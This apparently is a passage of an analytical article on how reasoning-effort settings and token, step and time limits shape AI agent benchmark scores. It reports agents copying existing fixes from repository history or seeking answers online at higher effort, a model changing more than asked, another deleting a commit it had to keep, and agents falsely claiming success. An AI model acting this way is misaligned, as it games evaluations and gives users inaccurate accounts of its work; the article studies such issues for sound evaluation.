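| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49.4% | 62.9% | 70.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.3% | 70.8% | 75.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 77.5% | 80.9% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 56.2% | 64.0% | 69.7% |
| Inkling | 31.5% | 36.0% | 37.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | Not offered | 71.9% | 71.9% |

Going from low to high effort helped all seven models that offer both levels. Going from high to the highest setting helped four of eight models, made no difference to two, and lowered the scores of Sol and Kimi K3.

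The totals also don't show how many tasks a model gained and lost between effort settings. Sol solved 76 of the 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at xhigh. At xhigh, it solved five tasks that it had failed at high, and failed eight that it had solved. Every model failed at least one Terminal-Bench task at its highest setting that it had solved at its lowest. On GPQA, where the models had four tries at each question, Inkling solved 16 more questions at medium effort than at low. It gained 21 questions and lost five, and it got each of those five wrong on all four tries at medium.

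The lost tasks may not mean that extra effort did harm, because each agent ran only once per task at each level. Sol's eight losses and five gains are well within what chance could produce. An agent with a 70% chance of solving a task at both levels will succeed at the lower one and fail at the higher one 21% of the time (0.7 × 0.3). Twenty such tasks would produce about four losses and four gains with no change in ability.

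Sun and colleagues therefore looked at repeated runs from DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks whose developers had run each model four times on each task at each effort level. Five of the eight models were in both studies. A task now counted as lost only if the model had solved it at least once at the lower level and failed all four times at the higher one. Every model still lost tasks at each step up in effort. Sonnet 5, for example, gained seven tasks and lost 12 from high to xhigh.

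Four runs at each effort level don't rule out chance either. If a model solves a task 20% of the time at both levels, it has a 59% chance of at least one success in four runs and a 41% chance of four failures. It will therefore succeed at least once at the lower level and never at the higher one 24% of the time, and the task will look lost. Sun and colleagues say that the losses occurred at rates comparable to chance. Their results show that a user can't count on a model to solve a task at a higher setting because it did so at a lower one, but not that higher effort makes a model worse at particular tasks.

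### The price of unneeded effort

The findings on cost are firmer. For each model, the team compared costs only on tasks that the model solved at every effort level, so that harder tasks couldn't raise the average at high effort. On SWE-Bench Pro, Sol's average cost for these tasks rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at xhigh. Its runs grew from 14.7 model calls to 28.4, and the extra input from those calls accounts for $0.43 of the increase. On Terminal-Bench, going from low to xhigh multiplied Sol's cost by 2.5 and Sonnet 5's by three. The largest increase for any model and benchmark was 42-fold.

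This comparison deliberately excludes every task where the effort setting could have changed whether the agent succeeded. It measures how much a user wastes by choosing a high setting for easy work, not whether that setting is worth using on a mix of easy and hard tasks.

Switching reasoning off didn't reliably save money. On tasks that Luna solved at every level, it made 21.5 calls on average with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort, and the runs without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much. Luna used no reasoning tokens in those runs but spent far more on rereading its growing context. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* similarly advises that, for most tasks, that model works better at low effort with reasoning on than with reasoning off, at about the same cost.

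### Copying the answer

Higher effort can also raise a score by making an agent more likely to look up an existing fix instead of solving the problem. SWE-Bench Pro uses real repositories whose developers have already fixed the problem. Its original test environment can include the repository's full history, which contains that fix. Sol read the fix on 15.9% of the tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at xhigh.

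Sol passed one task from the Open Library project both with reasoning off and at xhigh. With reasoning off, it wrote a working fix from the description and the code in 15 calls, for 19 cents. At xhigh, it did the same work, then searched the project's history, found the original fix and copied it over its own file. It also ran the tests that came with that fix and checked that the two versions matched byte for byte. That run took 27 calls and cost a dollar.

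The benchmark only checks whether the final code passes its tests, so a copied fix scores the same as an original one. Searching the history is the kind of extra step a thorough agent takes, so the score rises with effort, and on a chart this looks like better problem-solving. An evaluator has to read the agent's commands to tell whether it copied the fix.

To remove the shortcut, the team deleted the old history and blocked network access except to approved sources of software packages. Sol's score at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. It still tried to look up answers online on 68.2% of the tasks, compared with 9.1% at low effort, but the restrictions stopped it. After the change, all eight models scored 11.4 to 29.5 points lower at their highest setting. The table below shows how many points each model gained between its lowest and highest reasoning settings, before and after the change.

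| Model | Gain with fixes available | Gain with fixes removed |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 47.7 | 29.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 45.5 | 9.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 27.3 | 15.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.0 | −6.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 25.0 | 18.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.9 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 15.9 | 11.4 |
| GLM-5.2 (high to max) | 4.5 | −11.4 |

The average gain fell from 25.9 points to 8.2, so about two-thirds of the apparent benefit of effort disappeared. The average score fell only from 52.6% to 50.3% at the lowest settings, but from 78.4% to 58.5% at the highest, as expected if the missing fixes were the main cause. The benchmark's five-dollar limit may also have lowered scores at the highest settings, and the network restrictions could have blocked legitimate research. With 44 tasks and one run each, the figures for single models are rough.

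Removing access to the fixes also changed the rankings. At xhigh, Luna beat Sol, a larger model in the same family, by 6.8 points when the fixes were available and trailed it by 2.3 points when they weren't. Running every model at its highest setting on the original version partly measures how often each one searches for the answer.

### Retrying failures at the highest setting

Neither a low nor a high setting works better on every task, so Sun and colleagues propose starting the agent at its lowest reasoning setting and trying again at the highest only if an outside check shows that it failed. They report that this policy did at least as well as the highest setting alone for every model on every benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, it raised Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17.4%.

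The comparison of success rates is uneven because the policy gets up to two attempts and the fixed setting gets one. The team calculated the policy's results from runs it already had, counting a task as solved if either run had solved it. The policy therefore couldn't have scored below the highest setting, regardless of how effort affects success. It also used the benchmark's grading to decide when to retry, and many users have no such grading.

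The policy saved a median of 15.5% on SWE-Bench Pro with the fixes removed, but on Terminal-Bench it cost more than the highest setting for four of the eight models.

A fairer test in the paper's appendix gives every policy up to two attempts. It uses the DeepSWE runs and shows the success rate and average cost per task:

| Model | Lowest, then lowest | Lowest, then highest | Highest, then highest |
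|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 64.6%, $1.69 | 72.0%, $2.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.7%, $4.78 | 57.5%, $5.50 | 61.5%, $6.14 |

"Lowest" means low and "highest" means xhigh, except for GLM-5.2, where they mean high and max. When each policy got two attempts, running both at the highest setting solved the most tasks for all five models. The mixed policy is cheaper. It is a good alternative for Sol, because two runs at the highest setting scored 3.1 points higher but cost $2.25 more per task.

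The first two columns are also the paper's best evidence that higher effort itself helps. Both policies start with the same low-effort run and differ only in the effort setting of the second run. Raising that setting added 4.8 points for GLM-5.2, between 15 and 30 for Sonnet 5, Sol and Terra, and 54.3 for Luna.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

An earlier, larger study seems to show the opposite. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service, making 21,730 runs for about $40,000. Their summary lists "higher reasoning effort reducing accuracy in the majority of runs" among the surprising results, and Sun and colleagues repeat the claim.

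The detailed result is weaker than that. The study compared two effort settings in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. That count includes ties, so accuracy may have fallen in fewer than 21. If effort made no difference and there were no ties, accuracy would fall in about 18 of the 36 comparisons on average, and in 21 or more about one time in five by chance. The count is at least as consistent with an average effect near zero as with harm.

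It also treats a fall of one point the same as a fall of 20, and a few large gains could outweigh many small losses. Kapoor and colleagues plot the changes on a scale from −30 to +30 points but don't give an average in their main text.

The comparisons cover four models from 2025: OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 3.7. The o4-mini comparisons were between low and high effort. The other 24 compared a Claude model with reasoning off to the same model at "high", which meant a budget of 4,096 reasoning tokens in the software the team used. Docker's harness allows older Claude models four times as many at "high". Two-thirds of the comparisons therefore test whether a small amount of reasoning helps older models, and they provide little evidence about whether a 2026 model does better at max than at medium.

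### Claude Opus 5 at medium effort

Some newer models also do worse at their highest settings. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, tests whether the people who maintain a project would accept an agent's code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks written by maintainers of open-source projects. A solution scores zero if it breaks any rule that a maintainer would reject it for breaking. These rules can limit which files and how many lines the agent changes. Cognition runs each model five times at every effort level and reports the result from its best level.

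Claude Opus 5 did best at medium effort, scoring 53.4% on the 100 hardest tasks and 63.6% on all 150, according to Anthropic's system card. Its score declined above high effort. Anthropic says that at the higher levels Opus 5 tended to change more than the task required, for example by tidying up nearby code. When Anthropic added a brief instruction to stay within the task, performance recovered on most of the affected tasks.

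Anthropic concludes that the decline is not primarily a limitation of the model. That seems right about the model's ability to write the code, but a user who doesn't know to add the instruction still gets the unwanted changes. To its credit, Anthropic published the scores the model got without the altered prompt.

Testing every model at max effort would have understated Opus 5's performance here. LLM Reference, a site that copies Cognition's published results, lists GPT-6 Astra at 53.3% on the same 100 tasks, 0.1 points behind Opus 5, but at max effort. Readers could easily miss the difference in settings because the main results table in Anthropic's system card states that Opus 5 ran at max effort unless otherwise noted, and there is no note beside its 53.4% score. The two models may also have used different harnesses, since Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* lists several, including Claude Code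 and Codex.

Opus 5 scored much higher with more effort on a different benchmark, FrontierBench, which has 74 difficult terminal tasks in areas such as physics simulation and computational biology. Anthropic ran the model five times on each task. It scored 25% at low effort, 39% at high, 44.4% at xhigh and 43% at max, though the difference between xhigh and max is too small to show which is better. Compared with xhigh, high effort used 19% fewer output tokens and low effort used 64% fewer.

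Anthropic's guidance for Opus 5 fits both results. Anthropic recommends starting at high effort, using low and medium "liberally" wherever quality holds, and moving up to xhigh for demanding coding and agentic work. It also tells developers to retest the levels on their own tasks instead of carrying over settings from an older model. Because Opus 5 checks its work without being asked, Anthropic advises removing old instructions to verify everything, since they waste tokens without improving quality.

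### Better search without better strategy

In *ScrambleToolBench*, Toh, Majumder and colleagues (2026) asked whether extra effort leads agents to better methods or only to more successful searching. Their benchmark gives an agent 28 tools with meaningless names and five tasks to complete in a row. The agent has to learn what each tool does by trying it. In one version, seven of the tools swap names with one another between tasks.

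An agent that remembers the old names can find a missing tool cheaply. If the old name of tool A now runs tool B, the agent should try B's old name next, and so on until it reaches A. Following this trail takes six extra calls. Each task needs four tools, and the chance that at least one of them has moved is

1 − C(21,4) / C(28,4) ≈ 0.71,

where C(n,4) is the number of ways to choose four tools from n. The expected cost of recovering is therefore 0.71 × 6, or about 4.25 actions per task.

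In this version, higher effort raised the share of runs that finished all five tasks. Over 20 runs per setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 10% at low effort to 90% at high, and Sonnet 5 went from 60% to 100%, so the gap between them shrank from 50 points to 10. At low effort, Gemini quit early in all 18 of its failed runs, while Sonnet kept going until it reached the limit of 100 actions on a task.

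Neither model learned to follow the trail. When Sonnet found that a name had changed, it tried the next name on the trail within three actions 14.0% of the time at low effort and 14.1% at high effort, compared with 10.6% for random choice. Even at high effort, it took about 32 extra actions per task after the first, 7.5 times the number expected with the efficient method.

In Toh and colleagues' tests, higher effort made both Sonnet and Gemini far more likely to succeed. It also made Sonnet's search less wasteful, though it didn't produce a cleverer strategy. Between low and high effort, Sonnet's calls to names it had already tried fell from 164 to 132 per run. Counting failed runs, Sonnet used the most tokens per solved task at low effort (13,274, compared with 9,741 at medium and 11,652 at high), while Gemini's figure hardly changed. These results are more favourable to high effort than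 the paper's conclusion that more reasoning "only amplifies this expensive brute-force search".

### When extra effort helps

More effort helps most on tasks that a model can solve but usually doesn't at a lower setting. Luna's DeepSWE results are the clearest case, because a second try at low effort hardly helped and a try at xhigh often worked. More effort adds little when a model already scores near the top of the scale. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 97.5% at both high and max effort on its first set of abstract puzzles, and a rise from 88.3% to 90.4% on a harder set. Tasks can also be too hard for more effort to help, as when Claude Fable 5.1 doubled its spending on the Rails tickets and failed the same ones.

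The agent also needs a way to tell whether its work is right, because much of the extra effort goes into checking. Sun and colleagues used Sonnet 5 to label the steps in a sample of runs, including its own. According to these labels, Sonnet 5's checks per Terminal-Bench run rose from 6.6 at its lowest effort setting to 12.3 at its highest on tasks it passed at both settings, and from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both.

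Checks may not help if they test the wrong thing. On a task about DNA sequences, Sol at its highest setting reported that its answer met a numerical requirement, but the grader found that it did not. Sol's low-effort answer passed. When asked to clean up a repository, GLM-5.2 ran more checks at max than at its lower setting, but at max it also rewrote the history and removed a commit that the task required it to keep.

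On three benchmarks in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, agents that used tools to verify their work were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed. Some of that difference may arise because easier tasks are also easier to check. Still, a good test suite lets an agent put its effort into reliable checks on a programming task, and such checks often aren't available for a research report or a chart.

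Finally, the model has to turn extra reasoning into better actions, and this ability doesn't always carry over from one kind of work to another. Inkling scored 25.7% on AIME with reasoning off and 94.3% at max. On Terminal-Bench it scored 42.7% with reasoning off, higher than at any of its four reasoning levels. The margin over max is only five tasks, so chance could explain it, but the results show no gain like the one in mathematics. Desktop agents also vary. In the cua-speedrun tests, one Gemini model did better and cost less at medium effort than at low, while a newer one gained nothing from the same change on the same tasks.

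## Whether token, step and time limits cut some models off sooner

Extra effort can only help if a run lasts long enough for the agent to use it. Evaluators often stop every agent at the same limit, but agents use up steps, tokens and minutes at different rates, so the same limit can end one agent's run halfway through a task and never affect another's. On the desktop benchmark OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 leads Claude Opus 4.7 by eight points with a cap of 150 steps but trails it by one point with a cap of 500.

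### Step caps on OSWorld 2.0

*OSWORLD 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is meant to test computer work that takes a person an hour or more. Its 108 tasks take a skilled user a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as those in the original OSWorld. In one task, the agent files an expense claim. It has to read the employer's guidelines, find receipts in an email account and the matching charges at a bank, recover employee details from an earlier report, and deal with a message that arrives while it is working. Copies of 31 websites stand in for services such as email, banking and team chat, and they start in the same state on every run.

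The grader checks the computer's final state against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. A task counts as complete on the binary measure only if every checkpoint passes. Most checkpoints are ordinary code checks, and about 12% of the score comes from a language model's grading.

In the main comparison, each agent could take up to 500 steps per task. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* also lists results for smaller caps. It doesn't specify which cap each table uses, but the partial scores match those in Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) for 150, 300 and 500 steps. Each cell below shows binary completion, then the partial score.

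| Model and effort | 150 steps | 300 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 13.0% / 46.7% | 13.0% / 49.5% | 13.0% / 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, max | 4.6% / 20.3% | 13.0% / 39.8% | 13.9% / 49.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, max | 4.6% / 20.0% | 6.5% / 35.8% | 8.3% / 41.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium | 4.6% / 14.2% | 8.3% / 29.4% | 9.3% / 33.9% |
| MiniMax M3 | 1.9% / 8.2% | 3.7% / 16.6% | 4.6% / 22.3% |
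| Kimi K2.6 | 1.9% / 7.1% | 4.6% / 14.4% | 4.6% / 22.1% |

GPT-5.5 completes 14 tasks at every step cap. Opus 4.7 completes five when capped at 150 steps, then 14 and 15 as the cap rises. GPT-5.5 therefore finishes nearly three times as many tasks as Opus 4.7 at 150 steps, but the two are about equal at 500.

The difference comes from how much each model does in a step. GPT-5.5 always takes several actions per step when it can, while Opus 4.7 took one action per step in these runs. Under the 500-step cap, GPT-5.5 averaged 95 steps per task and Opus 4.7 averaged 318, so a 150-step cap would stop an Opus run of average length before its halfway point.

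Yuan and colleagues also ran Opus 4.7 with a tool that let it batch its actions. It then completed 18.2% of the tasks, averaging 597 tool calls in 161 steps. The single-action version could not have made that many calls, because its cap was 500. But batching may also help in other ways, and the partial score stayed almost the same, at 48.9%. The gain is only about four or five tasks, and some scores may be missing, because no whole number of tasks out of 108 gives 18.2%.

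Snorkel AI's cost figures also suggest that the larger caps made little difference to GPT-5.5. The $2,750 it lists for that model at 300 steps is apparently the total for all 108 tasks, or about $25.50 each. The cost per task is the same at 500 steps, so GPT-5.5 seems to have used almost none of the extra 200 steps. For Opus 4.7, the same calculation gives about $23 per task at 300 steps and $36 at 500.

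With Sonnet 4.6, higher effort raises the partial score but not the number of completed tasks. The partial score is six to eight points higher at max effort than at medium under every cap. The two settings complete the same number of tasks at the lowest cap, but medium completes more at the higher caps, with nine against seven at 300 steps and ten against nine at 500. Even this small lead is doubtful, because an appendix to the paper lists ten completed tasks for a run with the same partial score as the max-effort run. If the caps limited max effort more than medium, medium's lead should shrink steadily as the cap rises. Instead it shows no clear trend, going from zero to two tasks and then to one.

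### The choice of unit

Letting every agent batch its actions would make step caps fairer, but other limits would still affect the agents unequally. With batching, Claude Opus 4.8 used 103 steps per task, close to GPT-5.5's 95, but it generated 224,000 output tokens per task, compared with 37,000 for GPT-5.5. A cap of 100,000 output tokens would stop the average Opus 4.8 run before it was half finished and wouldn't affect the average GPT-5.5 run.

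Evaluators of SWE-Bench Pro have used step caps between 50 and 250 turns. AISI estimated from its own runs that the lowest cap corresponds to about 473,000 tokens and the highest to about 16 million. The highest cap allows five times as many turns but about 34 times as many tokens, mainly because the agent rereads a growing context on every turn.

### Mixed releases on the leaderboard

Scores under different step caps are comparable only if nothing else has changed. Yuan and colleagues advise comparing results only within one release of OSWorld 2.0, since corrections to the tasks, websites or code can affect scores. They used the 24 June 2026 release. According to Yutori, the official leaderboard has not changed since 25 June, so the results in the table above probably all come from that release.

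Newer results are harder to match to a benchmark release. Snorkel AI lists Claude Opus 5 at max effort twice, with binary completion of 44.3% and 31.4%, and doesn't give the release for either. That gap is larger than the one the step cap produced between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. A reader who compared one of these scores with the June results could mistake a change in the benchmark for a change in the model. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* charts only binary completion at 500 steps, but readers can check each run's step budget, effort and tool setting in its data file.

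### Scores at larger token budgets

AISI, which argues that a capped score is only a lower bound, has run the most systematic tests of token budgets. Its technical paper *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks with budgets of five to 30 million tokens, counting both input and output. It also used AISI's existing results on two sets of cybersecurity tasks, where the budgets went up to 50 and 100 million.

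Each model attempted every task in the five benchmarks ten times. In half of the attempts, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and in the other half, it received only a confirmation that the answer had been saved. The model could submit up to 999 answers per run, and when the conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the harness replaced the older turns with a summary.

For each run, the team recorded how many tokens the model had used when it first gave a correct answer. The score at a budget of t tokens is then

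S(t) = (number of runs first correct within t tokens) / (number of runs).

One long run therefore gives a result for every smaller token budget, so the evaluator doesn't need separate runs at one, two and five million tokens.

On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, the success rate rose steadily with the token budget. About 8% of the tasks needed at least 10 million tokens, and some needed up to 50 million. That 8% is about six tasks if it refers to the 71-task set the paper describes. Raising the budget from one million to 10 million tokens improved results by about 25% on two software benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro. The gain was about 22% on mathematics and academic questions, although the budget for the academic questions stopped at five million.

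The paper reports much smaller gains on software because its starting budget there is at the top of the range used in published evaluations. To make the benchmarks comparable, the last column below shows each gain divided by the logarithm of the factor by which the budget increased.

| Benchmark | Usual limit, in tokens | Larger budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
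| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| FrontierMath (research mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that scores on both software benchmarks, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, have little left to gain. That seems right for SWE-Bench Pro. For Terminal-Bench, the gain is small largely because they raised the budget by only 37%. Its score was still rising almost as fast as the FrontierMath score, and all six models were still improving when they reached 10 million tokens.

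HealthBench is the clear exception. All six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens, and more than 600 times as many tokens added almost nothing. This is likely because the questions come without tools, so a model has no program to run or test to pass. The team says the grading and the simple harness it used may also be causes.

Some of the improvement on the other benchmarks comes from letting models answer more than once. Counting the best answer instead of the first raised success by 10.4 points on Terminal-Bench and 14.4 on SWE-Bench Pro. A run counts as successful even if the model later replaces its correct answer with a wrong one. Scoring only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback lowered results on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro. A user who gets one final answer would therefore benefit less from a large budget than these curves show.

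Another experiment, *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), covers a wider range, from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All four agent systems it tested kept improving on all four benchmarks. It measures solution quality in Elo points, the rating system used in chess, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. Taking the best of repeated independent attempts gains exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, because the best of ten equally good attempts has 10-to-1 odds of beating one more. The agents' gains per tenfold increase reached a peak and then declined.

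### Why a fixed budget affects long tasks first

A token budget tends to cut off long tasks before short ones. AISI compared the time each task takes a skilled person with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve it. The data cover 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of AISI's cyber tasks. In both sets, the tokens needed grew roughly in line with

T = c·Hᵅ,

where T is the number of tokens, H is the human time, c is a constant and α is between about 0.7 and 1.0. If α is 1, a task that takes a person eight times as long needs eight times as many tokens. If α is 0.7, it needs about 4.3 times as many. Individual tasks vary a lot around this trend.

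If tokens were the only limit, the same formula implies that multiplying the budget by 20 would multiply the length of the longest task that fits within it by 20 to the power 1/α, which is 20 when α is 1 and about 72 when α is 0.7.

AISI's own time horizons, for narrow cyber tasks at an 80% success rate, rose much less. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate for the best current models from roughly two hours to 14, a factor of seven, and for one recent model from about 40 minutes to four hours, a factor of six. Something besides the budget must have kept these models from reaching longer tasks, probably their limited ability.

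This argument depends on α, and AISI's examples don't fit the range it gives. It says that a task that takes a human one minute takes an agent thousands of tokens, and that a week of work takes billions. With α at 1, if the one-minute task took 10,000 tokens, a 40-hour week of work would take only 24 million. For the week to take a billion, α would have to be about 1.5, and 20 times the tokens would then let an agent complete tasks about 7.6 times as long, close to what AISI observed. The fitted range deserves more weight than these round-number examples, but AISI hasn't published the full analysis yet.

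Runs that stopped improving before using all their tokens are better evidence that ability matters. The Last Ones, a simulated network with 32 steps to complete, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so under a smaller budget every model would have seemed unable to finish. But the oldest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, stopped improving well short of the end before using up its 100-million-token budget, so more tokens would probably have helped it little.

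Some tasks need budgets far beyond any of these. In Epoch AI's MirrorCode, models rebuild existing programs from scratch, which can take an engineer weeks. According to AISI, a recent model used up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode to make progress that earlier models couldn't. That is 400 times the 2.5 million tokens AISI used for its published cyber trend. The example shows that a run can make use of a billion tokens. But AISI doesn't say whether the earlier models had the same budget, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the budget.

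### Newer models and the speed of progress

If newer models make better use of a large budget, a fixed limit will understate their ability more than that of older models. AISI found this on its cyber tasks, where the trend in time horizons among models released over the past year is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had estimated, at the smaller budget and over a longer period, that horizons double every 4.7 months. If that trend were 60% steeper, they would double about every 2.9 months.

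The 14-hour estimate is less certain than the two-hour one because a higher cap leaves AISI with fewer failures to use in estimating a time horizon. The 60% figure is therefore less reliable than the broader conclusion that the measured speed of progress depends on the budget.

The pattern is also less general than AISI's summary suggests. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much each model gained per tenfold increase in tokens once it had started to solve tasks. Newer models clearly gained more on the cyber tasks, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench. The link between release date and gain was weak or absent on SWE-Bench Pro, Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. Each benchmark other than the cyber tasks included only six models, so even the clearer results on FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench depend on a few comparisons.

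Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks, succeeded more consistently at tasks they could solve on five, and used fewer tokens on only four. A budget large enough to test an older model fairly may therefore be too small for its successor, which can attempt harder tasks that need more tokens. However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

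### Time limits on day-long tasks

ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) shows how agents' scores change when they have at least 12 hours for each task. Its 134 tasks include scientific data analysis, large software projects and mathematical proofs. Human experts spent an average of 57 hours on a task. An agent can submit its work repeatedly and get feedback, and its score at any moment is its best so far, on a 0–100 scale.

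| Model | 2 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours | Share of 12-hour score reached in 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 48.1 | 51.3 | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 44.5 | 48.4 | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 36.5 | 39.3 | 76% |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 32.9 | 37.4 | 70% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.3 | 29.0 | 31.0 | 75% |

A short time limit would have made little difference to the ranking here, since all five models keep the same order from two hours to 12. Four of them reach about the same share of their final score in the first two hours. GLM-5.1 progresses more slowly at first, so a two-hour limit would slightly understate its performance. It trails GPT-5.4 by 3.7 points at two hours and by 1.9 at 12, but the gap may have narrowed partly because GPT-5.4's service became less available in the second half of the experiment.

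The size of the context window may matter more than the time limit in this comparison. Opus 4.8 could mostly hold a million tokens of history before the harness had to summarise it, while the other models could hold 200,000 or 256,000. ByteDance Seed ran Opus 4.8 with both the larger and a smaller window on a subset of 42 tasks, and it scored 4.4 points higher with the larger one after 12 hours. That difference is bigger than Opus 4.8's 2.9-point lead over GPT-5.5 on the full set.

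One long run scored higher than several short ones with the same total time. On 17 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 when it worked for 12 hours without a break, and 36.1 when it made six separate two-hour attempts and kept the best. An evaluator who sets a two-hour limit and allows several tries would miss some of what the agent can do by building on its earlier work.

The average scores follow a smooth curve,

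S(t) = M / (1 + (h/t)ᵇ),

where t is the time spent, M is the score the curve approaches, h is the time at which it reaches half of M, and b sets how steep it is. ByteDance Seed fitted this curve to the first 6.5 hours and predicted the scores up to 12 hours with a typical error of less than one point. An evaluator might therefore be able to estimate results at a higher limit without paying for every run in full. The forecast covered less than twice the observed time, however, and it works only for averages over many tasks.

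Single runs are much less regular. In one, GPT-5.5 tried to reproduce the published analysis of a gravitational-wave signal. Only 27 of its 224 submissions clearly improved its best score. Its largest advance came between the fourth and fifth hours, after broad changes had stopped helping. A four-hour limit would have ended the run just before that advance, and the model would have seemed to have reached the limit of its ability.

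### Output limits per turn

OSWorld 2.0 also limited how much a model could write in one turn, to 16,000 tokens for most models and 8,000 for MiniMax M3. The 16,000-token limit is a quarter of what Anthropic advises for its models at their two highest effort levels, and OSWorld 2.0 ran several of them at those levels.

The limits probably affected few turns. Opus 4.8 wrote an average of about 2,200 tokens per step with batching and 1,400 without, and MiniMax M3 averaged about 220. But averages can hide a few very long turns. Yuan and colleagues give no scores for the same model under a higher output limit, so the effect on the results is unknown.

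The best available evidence on limits per turn concerns reasoning tokens. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 16,000 of them per model call because "Humanity's Last Exam" had reported that accuracy peaks there. That suggests a lower limit would reduce accuracy on difficult questions and a higher one wouldn't help. This may not hold for agents, which can spread their reasoning over hundreds of turns.

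### Agents that can see their limit

An agent running low on budget can stop refining one part of a task and start on the next only if it knows how much of the budget remains. Anthropic says its models use the countdown in its advisory budgets to pace themselves, but the models that Zhou and colleagues tested had trouble managing their credits.

The OSWorld 2.0 results show no obvious sign that Opus 4.7 adjusted its pace to the step limit. After 150 steps, which is 47% of its average run, it had earned 41% of the partial score it would reach with a cap of 500. I would expect about that much from an agent that worked at a steady rate until the harness stopped it. An agent hurrying to finish would probably have earned more by then.

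A direct test would run the same agent on the same tasks with the same cap, once with a countdown and once without. If the countdown raised the score, the difference would show how much the agent had gained by planning. The result would also affect how evaluators can use AISI's method of reading scores at small budgets from one long run. That method assumes the agent would have behaved the same way under a smaller limit, but an agent that could see the smaller limit might have chosen a quicker approach from the start.

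### Telling a run that was cut off from one that failed

An evaluator first needs a record of why each run ended, which McFadyen and colleagues kept. Their harness stopped a run when feedback confirmed that the model's answer was correct, when the model kept repeating the same answer, or when it ran out of tokens. On Terminal-Bench, among runs in which the model got feedback, 65.8% ended with a correct answer, 21.0% with repetition and 13.2% because the tokens ran out. The token limit therefore ended 39% of the unsuccessful runs. On SWE-Bench Pro, it ended only about 1% of them. The models there had settled on a wrong answer and kept repeating it, so a larger budget would probably not have helped.

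Running out of budget doesn't prove that the budget caused the failure, because the agent may have been repeating the same steps without making progress. Yuan and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to label the behaviour in each OSWorld 2.0 run, and people then checked the labels. A run could have several labels.

| Model | Held back by step or time limit | Stopped too early or wrongly reported success | Repeated unproductive attempts |
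|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1 of 108 | 90 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 84 | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 86 | 98 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34 | 81 | 103 |

These counts give an upper bound on how much the limits lowered each score. If GPT-5.5 had completed the one task where a limit held it back, its score would have risen from 13.0% to 13.9%. If Opus 4.7 had completed all 26 of its affected tasks, its score would have risen from 13.9% to about 38%. It would surely have completed far fewer, because it often repeated unproductive attempts, but the 500-step cap still leaves more doubt about its score than about GPT-5.5's.

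All four models stopped too early much more often than they ran into a limit, and a higher cap can't help an agent that wrongly treats the task as finished. No model in the paper's comparison completed any of the longest OSWorld 2.0 tasks, which take a person more than 163 minutes. GPT-5.5 almost never ran out of steps, so its failures on those tasks must also have other causes.

To find out whether a limit caused a failure, an evaluator can save the agent's state when the run stops, then let the agent continue with a larger budget. If the agent then succeeds, the limit caused the failure. If it uses the extra budget and still fails, that is evidence that it lacks the ability.

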